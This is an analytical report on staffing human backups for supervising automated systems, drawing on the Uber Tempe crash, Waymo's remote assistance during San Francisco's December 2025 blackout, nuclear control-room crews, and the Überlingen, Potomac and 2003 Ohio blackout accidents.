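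The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest look, 26.5 seconds, occurred without incident on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

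| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead, but doesn't recognise her as one | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, then holds back its response for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

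Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the gentler braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, it left emergency braking to the operator. Uber had given up a second person as a backup, and its system also disabled a machine backup, Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, whenever the software drove. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

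The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year Uber found through these reviews that 18 operators had broken its phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator.

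Uber put two people back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. This time it explicitly required the passenger to monitor the road and the software as well as tag events. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

### Would the second operator have helped?

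The records don't support the explanation that Uber overloaded the driver by giving her two jobs. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes and that it had not prompted her to do anything. If removing the second operator contributed, it did so because nobody else was in the car to watch the road or her.

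A second person in the car would have had little time to spot the pedestrian and warn the driver. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. If the driver took another 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, the passenger would have had to shout at least 2.9 seconds before impact, which was within 2.7 seconds of the car first detecting the pedestrian. A passenger watching the road might have shouted in time, but one typing on a laptop probably would not have.

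A colleague could more easily have noticed the phone, having had 39 minutes on public roads to see it and object. Most people would also hesitate to watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them. This fits the laboratory finding that people keep up their effort when they expect feedback on their own performance. But colleagues can also chat or tolerate each other's habits.

One crash can't show how much a second operator reduces risk. Measuring that would require comparing the miles driven, hazards met and mistakes made by one-person and two-person crews. Uber's earlier record is of little help. From September 2016 to the crash, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents with the software driving, and the test car struck something in only two of them. The second operator's effect can't be isolated in the later record, because Uber changed the software, braking, cameras and speed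 limit at the same time as the crew, and at first tested only on a one-mile loop.

### Tesla's drivers and remote operators

Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* describes a regulatory filing in which Tesla said its California robotaxi service used both in-car drivers and remote operators based in the United States. The driver is the primary supervisor, and the remote operators help with unusual problems such as unexpected road closures and emergency scenes.

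Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote operators can not only advise but also take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Like the hospital's shuttles, a service with one driver aboard and another at a distance needs a clear rule about whose command prevails.

In its filing, Tesla cited a San Francisco power cut that stranded Waymo's driverless cars as a reason to prefer its own arrangement with American staff. The comparison is weak evidence about where remote staff should be based, because a Tesla with somebody at the wheel can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without waiting for a remote operator.

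### Seventy people and 3,000 vehicles

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics publication, compares this ratio with others that a newsletter collected from companies' earnings calls.

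| Service | Vehicles per remote operator | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | The newsletter divided the fleet by the agents on duty |
| WeRide | 40, up from 10 a year earlier | The company's earnings call |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | The same Swedish article |
| Pony AI | 20 | The newsletter |

Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is, though it acknowledges that local conditions differ. WeRide can hardly be at such different stages of development in two places, so its ratios of 3 and 40 must partly reflect local roads, local rules or how new the service is.

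Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* says that 70 people "oversee" Waymo's fleet, but these agents respond when a vehicle requests help, so the ratio of 43 vehicles per person does not mean that each agent watches 43 vehicles. An agent who did try to watch that many, looking at each for 5 seconds, would take more than three and a half minutes to return to the same vehicle.

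The fleet figure includes vehicles that are charging or parked. Waymo says its vehicles cover over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If they average 15 mph on the road, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. More will be moving at busy times.

The 70 staff include the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents. These are only the people on duty at one time, and the whole workforce is much larger. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. On that schedule, keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes four people, so 70 desks would need 280, not counting holiday cover.

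The disclosure does imply an upper limit on how much help the vehicles get. Seventy agents can give at most 70 hours of help in an hour, or about 11 seconds per mile driven. At 15 mph a mile takes four minutes, so Waymo's vehicles have an agent's attention for less than 5% of their driving time. Human Progress (2026) is therefore right to conclude from the figures that these are not "just remote-controlled cars".

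How often the vehicles ask for help remains unknown. If agents are busy half the time, Waymo's fleet makes about 1.8 requests per passenger ride if each request takes 30 seconds, or about 0.4 if each takes two minutes. Both rates fit the published numbers. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

### Different jobs under one title

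A company may have fewer vehicles per remote worker simply because it asks those workers to do more. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only the Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. Aurora's assistants can send advice to trucks but can't drive them. Tesla's can drive, so each handles only one car at a time.

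Passengers also take up operators' time. The operators that Elektroniktidningen describes talk to passengers as well as studying the vehicle's sensor data, while Waymo has a separate team for riders. A company that moved passenger calls to another team would have more vehicles per operator even if the vehicles needed as much help as before.

The nature of the job also determines how much the network delay matters. Markey's office collected one-way delays from several companies:

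| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 back to it |

Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, which could matter next to a pedestrian. For a stationary vehicle that has sent a request to proceed, an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines matters much less than the seconds an agent takes to understand the scene, or the minutes the vehicle may wait for an agent.

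### The evening the traffic lights went out

Waiting became the main problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing six weeks later.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the company had also designed them to sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and to wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in the service. They had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same evening, and requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. A pooled team cannot keep up when a single cause leads so many vehicles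 to request help at once.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) sets out what the city's emergency services recorded. Together with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals begin to fail. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. |
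| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own depots have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance. A stopped Waymo holds it up, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car in the way of a fire crew. Ten minutes later a dispatcher is still on hold. |
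| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stranded cars. |

After the suspension, cars that were already out still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, and many of them probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two stops per vehicle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles and reported more than 1,500 robotaxis.

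Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In over 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. These figures are reassuring about the driving software, but they don't show how long the stops lasted, and even a short stop can do great harm in the wrong place. At the hearing that SFCTA describes, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

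In an interview with Fortune (2025), self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Cars that stop and request help in uncertain situations are working as designed, and a company that uses this design must be able to respond to those requests.

### The second line that failed with the first

The city could reach Waymo through a hotline for emergency workers. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. The hotline therefore didn't work as an independent backup during the emergency.

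A small reserved team could probably have prevented this. If each call had taken an agent two minutes, the evening's 31 calls would have taken about an hour in total. If the calls had arrived at random and two people had done nothing but answer them, only about 2% would have had to wait. Real calls come in clusters, and police or fire crews may have made additional calls, so the city might have needed three or four people, which is still few compared with the 70 on duty. Somebody also had to move the car, so answering the calls would not have been enough.

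When nobody at Waymo could do that, firefighters and other emergency workers became the backup, on an evening when emergency call operators were receiving about 40% more calls than usual. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency workers had to move two. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers relocated cars, and it suspects the true number is higher because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also recorded seven cases of stopped Waymos blocking buses and other transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes, and probably undercounted these delays for the same reason.

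The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. In December the mayor intervened again, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that he asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately".

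### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. The hospital's plan needs a similar observable trigger. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service. An alert at 5 pm could have saved much of that time if somebody had had the authority to act on it.

The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The simulations of merging traffic showed that preventing requests is usually more effective than hiring people to answer them.

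But the change also removes a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often agents used to refuse permission to proceed. The check mainly caused delay if they nearly always agreed, but if they stopped even a few cars from entering a junction at the wrong moment, Waymo has given up some protection to keep traffic moving. Neither its blog post nor its filing includes a count of refusals, which would be the most useful number for judging the decision.

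The blackout setting also covers only power outages. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, crowds or closed bridges, and they might lose the network Waymo would use to send them new instructions. Waymo described more general measures for such cases, including a way to rank operational problems by urgency, more training for hotline staff and better staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many staff it would add. The city also asked Waymo to connect its software directly to the messages that tell self-driving cars to avoid an emergency scene, but the company's representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

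Ranking problems by urgency may be harder than it sounds. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When cars are stuck in a line, an agent can't get the second one moving until someone has moved the first. If each agent handles one car's request, they also need a colleague who looks at the whole street and decides which car should move first.

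Supervisors on the city's governing board also questioned the use of staff in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location had played no part in the failure. The evidence supports him on this point, because a tenth of a second of extra network delay can't explain a wait of many minutes. The wait depended on how many people could answer and how many could move a car.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

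In San Francisco, cars waited too long for an answer. In another case, a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out and was loading students, according to an NTSB investigation cited by Markey's office.

The case weakens all seven companies' assurance to the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works best when the car can clearly detect the danger, for example if an assistant tells it to drive into a wall. When the car requests help identifying an object, its software is already uncertain, so it is poorly equipped to correct the assistant's answer.

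Markey's office gives no timings, so it is unclear whether a second assistant would have had time to help. If the car was standing still when it sent its question, a second answer would have delayed it by only a few seconds, and there is no good reason to rush when a car may be facing a stopped school bus. If the car was still moving, it should have stopped before anyone discussed the question.

A second assistant who answered without seeing the first one's reply would roughly halve the wrong clearances, even if their errors were highly dependent, for example because both saw the same poor image. The company needs the second answer only when the first would let the car proceed, because waiting by mistake does little harm.

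A rule requiring two answers to every request would have made the San Francisco backlog far worse. A rule requiring them only for requests about school buses would add very little work if those are a small share of all requests. The company could also drop the question and, whenever the car detects a possible school bus with its sign out, have the car wait until the bus moves off or an agent can see it clearly.

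Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delayed the picture, and both questions remain open. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and hold local licences, though Waymo told the senator that it trains them in American road law. Rules about school buses differ between countries, so training could well matter. A slow connection is a less likely explanation, because a bus keeps its sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second.

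### Rules about numbers, speed and duties

Uber didn't need Arizona's permission to remove its second operator. The order that governed testing there in 2017 required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary, so one operator was enough. The NTSB found that the state's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

Rules on remote supervision can specify how many operators a company needs, how fast they must respond or what they must do. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, because of concerns about safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the requirement. This is a second-hand account, so a company planning a service in China would need to check the current rules for its city. The ratios of 20 and 40 vehicles per operator that Pony AI and WeRide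 reported would fit a looser rule if they describe Chinese operations.

At one person to three vehicles, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 vehicles. The 829 cars that passed through San Francisco's blackout would have had about 276 people, almost certainly enough to handle their requests for help that evening. On ordinary days most of those people would have had little to do. An inspector can easily check a fixed ratio, but the ratio requires just as many people when a company's software needs less help, and it doesn't show whether the staff can move a stranded car.

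KQED reports that a 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Each company can decide how many people it needs to meet that limit. Under this rule, a dispatcher could have told within 30 seconds that Waymo was in violation during the hotline failure in December.

The limit covers only the time an operator takes to answer the phone. An operator who answers in 10 seconds and then takes 40 minutes to move the car has met the limit, even if an ambulance has been waiting the whole time. A second limit, on the time from the call until the road is clear, would come closer to what the emergency services need, but it would have to allow for cars that have broken down or crashed.

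California also requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more. Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports but disclosed the December totals voluntarily. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of such stops to be public. It has also asked the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans with local agencies.

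No federal standard governs remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The office has announced that Markey will introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for remote staff's location, their qualifications and acceptable network delay. The announcement doesn't mention how many staff a company must have or how long a vehicle may wait for one. A company could therefore meet a strict limit on network delay and still leave its cars at junctions without working traffic lights for as long as Waymo did in December.

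## What happened in nuclear, air traffic and power-grid control rooms

Companies have supervised driverless vehicles remotely for only a few years, but control-room teams have divided the supervision of dangerous processes among their members for decades. Official investigators have recorded in detail how some of those arrangements failed.

A nuclear control room is fairly similar to the hospital's. Automatic systems keep the reactor steady for months, while the crew watches for rare faults and follows written procedures when one appears. Power grids work in much the same way, with relays that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second and operators who look after the whole network.

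Air traffic control is different because much of it is active control. A controller tells pilots where to go and when they may land, and the traffic soon gets into difficulty if he stops. His job is closer to remote assistance for vehicles that need help constantly and can't stop to wait for it. A busy controller probably has less trouble with boredom than Ruth does, and more with conflicting duties.

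Investigators study the nights that ended badly. Their reports show how an arrangement can fail but say little about how often it works.

### The adviser who came after Three Mile Island

US regulations require a nuclear site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two reactor operators. One senior operator must be in the control room while the reactor runs, and another licensed person must stay at the controls. Someone else can therefore inspect a pump without leaving the controls unattended.

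During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They were all working from the same misleading instruments, so a larger crew would not necessarily have caught the mistake. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had another valve closed to stop the leak.

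The NRC then required every plant to have a shift technical adviser on duty by 1 January 1980. The adviser needed an engineering degree or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. His job was to help the shift supervisor understand what was happening, and his education differed from the operators'. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC staff's evaluation of a new crew plan, and that evaluation recounts the post's history.

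The NRC intended the post as a stopgap until operators had better training. In 1985 it let plants choose between a dedicated adviser and one who was also a senior operator, and said it preferred the second. Its advisory committee on reactor safety had endorsed the combined post a year earlier, though NRC staff note that the committee's letter included some differing views.

An adviser who is also a supervisor knows the plant from running it and can give orders as well as advice. But an accident creates work for both jobs at once, and if he has been directing the crew, he has helped form the opinion he is supposed to question. If the crew and the adviser would each misread 10% of events, THERP's equations put the share that both misread at 1.45% when the dependence between them is low and 5.5% when it is high.

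A plant can avoid some of that loss if the combined adviser stops directing people as soon as an accident starts, but another senior operator must then be free to take over. In 1989 the NRC still praised the adviser for bringing an "independent engineering and accident assessment capability" to the shift. That description fits the dedicated post better than the combined post the NRC had recommended.

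### Checking a valve now or later

Nuclear staff also have a second person check individual actions, such as closing the right valve. The second person checks either during the action (concurrent verification) or later and separately (independent verification).

Suppose a technician picks the wrong valve in 10 out of 1,000 jobs, and a checker whose errors were unrelated to his would miss 10% of those mistakes. Two people standing at the same valve with the same work order are likely to make the same mistake, so this example assumes high dependence for the concurrent check and low dependence for the independent one.

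| Type of check | Wrong valves closed, per 1,000 jobs | Errors left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Concurrent | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Independent | 10 | 1.45 |

The independent check leaves far fewer errors, but all ten errors still occur and remain until the checker arrives. It suits the valves of a standby pump, where an error does no harm until somebody needs the pump. A concurrent check is better for an action that could shut down the only running pump. A plant can use both checks for the most serious steps.

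A blind second opinion from Owen on a stopped shuttle has the advantages of both. The hospital should record when he answered and what he could see at the time, because two signatures on a form would look the same whichever of these checks was used.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, wanted crews to run up to twelve of them from one control room. The usual staffing table covers no more than two reactors per control room, and the rule about staying at the controls would have required up to twelve operators. The company first proposed a crew of six, including an adviser, and tested it on a simulator in 2016. In 2019 it tested a crew of three with no adviser. One person was both shift manager and control room supervisor, and two operators worked the controls. The plan also requires one of those two operators to hold a senior licence.

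Two crews each worked through three scenarios. In one, damage to a reactor core was unavoidable. Another combined a severe fault in one module with trouble in a second. The third affected all the modules at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. Both crews finished every time-limited task with time to spare. The only task left undone was an administrative one with no deadline.

The operators rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100:

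| Position | Average workload | Lowest and highest averages |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor operator | 21 | 15 and 28 |
| Second reactor operator | 13 | 10 and 15 |
| Supervisor and shift manager | 18 | 11 and 25 |

The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the unwinnable scenario. Operators averaged 97% on questionnaires about the state of the plant and never scored below 90%.

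The results are good, but they come from only two crews. If one crew in five couldn't cope with these scenarios, two crews chosen at random would both pass 64% of the time. These operators had also taken part in an earlier round of tests, for which they had 260 hours of classes and 120 hours in the simulator.

The tests also concentrated on busy periods. Such low scores in scenarios designed to be hard suggest that an ordinary shift would be very quiet, which is a concern given the experiments on vigilance. All three operators were in the room when each scenario began, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site.

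The NRC staff accepted the plan in May 2021, mainly because the reactors can stay safe for a long time without operator action. Operators do not have to do anything in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. In rarer and more severe accidents, only two human actions matter, and one person can do either from the control room. In the most demanding case the company analysed, the crew had about 90 minutes to act.

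Their approval applies only to a plant that keeps these features, along with displays that track safety functions and lead directly to the right procedure. The plant also needs more staff than the three licensed operators, because the tests assumed that other people would handle refuelling, fight fires and call outside agencies.

### Removing the second name from a duty

NRC staff told the commissioners that NuScale gave three reasons for dropping the adviser: better displays, less need for operators to act, and better training for senior operators. NuScale had also reviewed the adviser's work task by task. Of the 27 tasks on the final list, 17 were oversight tasks that the supervisor also had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were notifications that could wait.

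The company argued that leaving the 17 oversight tasks to the supervisor alone would not significantly add to his workload. That is true, because he already did all 17, but workload does not measure what the adviser contributed by doing them too. In a duty table like the hospital's, removing the adviser would leave the supervisor's row unchanged but take one name out of each of the 17 task columns. A backup will therefore look easy to remove in any analysis that considers only workload.

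NuScale and the NRC staff both answer that the second senior operator can give independent advice. That is true, but this operator has the same training as the supervisor and has been working the controls beside him. The NRC staff judged that better training alone would not justify dropping the adviser, and relied on the lack of urgent tasks and the time available to phone an engineer. That seems reasonable as long as the crew realises when it needs an engineer's help.

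NuScale has since developed another design, the US460. When NRC staff reviewed it, they approved of the way NuScale was developing the control room, but the human-factors design was not yet complete.

Rules for new reactors have moved in the same direction. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a separate set of regulations for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), a company that uses Part 53 can base its number of licensed operators on its own analysis, whereas under the older rules an unusual crew would need an exemption. The law firm Perkins Coie adds that if a plant's safety case doesn't depend on human action, "generally licensed" operators replace those who hold individual licences. Simulator tests like NuScale's are therefore likely to matter more,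 and it will matter more whether they measure what a backup adds.

### A quiet night over Lake Constance

Shortly before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner carrying schoolchildren collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Controllers at the Swiss company Skyguide in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

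Skyguide had two controllers on duty, but one was resting. A rule required at least two, but Taipei Times (2004) reported that the company had relaxed it for quiet periods at night. The remaining controller covered two workstations. At one he was responsible for the two aircraft that collided, and at the other he was guiding a delayed airliner towards Friedrichshafen. He needed to phone Friedrichshafen about the airliner, but the main telephone system was off for maintenance and the backup line had a fault. He did not tell the Tupolev to descend until 43 seconds before the collision.

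Several backups failed that night. Maintenance had also disabled the visual warning of conflicts on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and phoned Zurich repeatedly, but could not get through. Collision alarms on board the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, while the controller was telling the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

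Each of these decisions probably looked safe because traffic was light, which is a sensible time to let a colleague rest or to work on the telephones and radar system. Nobody seems to have considered what the control room would lose if all of this happened on the same night. The hospital could make the same mistake if it updated its video software and sent Owen on his break at 3 a.m., both because so few shuttles were running.

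The Tupolev's co-pilot was a further backup. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, he had no assigned function on the flight, and official documents disagreed about whether the captain or an instructor was in command. When the alarm ordered a climb, the co-pilot pointed this out in time, but he had no defined role in resolving the conflict with the controller's instructions. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend.

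The investigators treated the staffing as an underlying cause. They found that Skyguide had failed to keep every open workstation staffed at night and had for several years tolerated one controller working while the other rested. The immediate causes they listed were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the alarm.

News reports differed on who was to blame for the collision. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* blamed the controller and pilots first and Skyguide in part, while FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators criticised Skyguide rather than the controller. The second account is more useful for planning shifts, because one person was doing a job that needed two. FlightGlobal reports that Skyguide afterwards used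 three.

International rules also changed, so pilots must now follow the collision alarm even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Two jobs in the Washington tower

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. One controller in the airport's tower was working both the runway traffic and helicopter positions, which are normally separate.

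NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found that the tower had enough people on duty to split the combined positions, including three certified controllers who were on a break. Under the tower's own procedure, the helicopter position should normally have had its own controller until 9:30 pm on weekdays. The collision happened at 8:48 pm on a Wednesday, and the tower had kept the two positions combined since 3:40 pm. The controller on duty had taken over both at 7:28 pm. Supervisors could combine the positions at their discretion, and revisions in 2023 and 2024 had removed the requirement to log when and why they did so. Investigators could not find out why the positions were combined that day.

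Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller had twelve aircraft on his frequency, five of them helicopters. He spent 72 of the last 120 seconds talking or listening on the radio. If he could scan the traffic only between calls, he had 48 seconds for twelve aircraft, or four seconds each. Pilots talked over one another, and one airliner's crew had to call three times.

The controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet two minutes before the collision. They replied that they could see it and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and he agreed. He meant to warn the jet about the helicopter too, but other calls kept him from doing so. Pilots at this airport had taken on this responsibility successfully so often that the investigators think he no longer expected the arrangement to fail. He was in effect relying on the helicopter's crew as a backup, and they had probably identified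 the wrong aircraft.

### Two colleagues in the same room

An assistant controller sat near him, and her duties included warning him about conflicts. She was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the conflict alert sounded. The NTSB concluded that she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes until later. But combining the two positions had also increased her work, because she had to listen to both frequencies. When two jobs are combined, the backup may have more work to do just as the primary supervisor starts to need help.

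The operations supervisor had the authority to split the positions. Interviewers later asked all three to rate the traffic from 1 to 5:

| | Volume | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Assistant | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 3 | 2 |

The supervisor, who could have changed the staffing, thought the traffic was easier than anyone else did. He recalled the controller handling one helicopter at a time in the last hour, but the controller had been handling between three and five for the last 20 minutes. The supervisor had been in position for nearly two and a half hours without a break. The controllers' labour agreement says they should not have to work more than two hours at a stretch, but it doesn't cover supervisors. The investigators think that complacency and his long time in the position had probably reduced his alertness.

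The controller could have asked for help. He had considered it 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he felt "a little overwhelmed", but then a helicopter left the area. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived. The tower had no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief.

The number of aircraft would have been a better trigger for splitting the positions. The controller reached ten aircraft about 13 minutes before the collision, so a rule to split the positions at ten would probably have left enough time to call somebody back from a break. When the conflict alert sounded, about 20 seconds remained. In one study that the investigators cite, experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect an abnormal event, depending on the type of event.

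The controller reacted within two seconds of the alert. He asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed the talk switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind".

### How much the combination mattered

The NTSB judged the combined positions to be a cause, though not the main one. Its finding of probable cause starts with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings about it. The finding later lists the workload of the combined positions, which weakened the whole tower team's grasp of the situation.

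The investigators say only that the helicopter "might have received" a better and earlier warning from a separate helicopter controller. That controller would have followed five aircraft while his colleague followed seven, and the first duty of his position was to keep helicopters away from arriving aircraft.

Some of the tower's controllers nevertheless preferred the combined position when helicopter traffic was light. It spared them from coordinating with a colleague, and one said it helped him build a bigger picture. Their preference is reasonable, because when two people split the jobs, a helicopter and a jet on a collision course are under different controllers, who have to talk to each other. The benefit disappears once one person has too many aircraft to keep in mind, and others may notice the overload before that person does.

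The NTSB recommended time limits for supervisors and a written reason whenever anyone combines another position with the runway position. Following these recommendations will require staff, but the tower's number of certified controllers available for duty fell from 25 at the time of the accident to 20 a year later, even though its authorised number had risen to 30.

### An afternoon of silent alarms in Ohio

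On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force published a final report in 2004 describing three organisations that each had part of the information. FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, a reliability coordinator based in Indiana, monitored FirstEnergy and its region. PJM, another reliability coordinator, did the same for AEP, a neighbouring utility.

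FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled soon after 2:14 pm. The operators got no warning of this, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well. The server that ran the software failed at 2:41 pm, and the system moved all its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators that they had no alarms. From 3:05 pm to 3:42 pm, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down.

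MISO should have provided a second check on the network. It relied on a program that worked out the state of the network every few minutes and tested what would happen if another line failed. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic runs to correct a data error, then went to lunch without turning them back on. A colleague noticed at about 2:40 pm, but missing information about another line then kept the program from producing usable results. It was working properly again at 4:04 pm, about two minutes before the failure began to spread out of control.

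AEP staff phoned FirstEnergy at 2:32 pm about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3:19 pm to say they had confirmed it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms. AEP's information came from separate equipment and was correct, but the operator gave more weight to his own system.

The task force thought that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, might have prevented the wider blackout. But this would have meant deliberately cutting power to a great many customers, and doing so needlessly if the danger had not been real. Operators are unlikely to do that unless they know what is happening and are certain they have the authority. MISO and PJM also had no joint procedure for when one of them saw a problem in the other's area near their boundary.

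The task force listed FirstEnergy's poor awareness and the coordinators' inadequate support among its four groups of causes. It recommended clearer authority in emergencies, stricter communication, and legally enforceable reliability standards to replace voluntary compliance. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

Current standards require a utility to follow a coordinator's operating instruction unless doing so would break the law, endanger people or damage equipment. The person receiving a spoken instruction repeats it back, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct. A later standard requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm system has stopped working.

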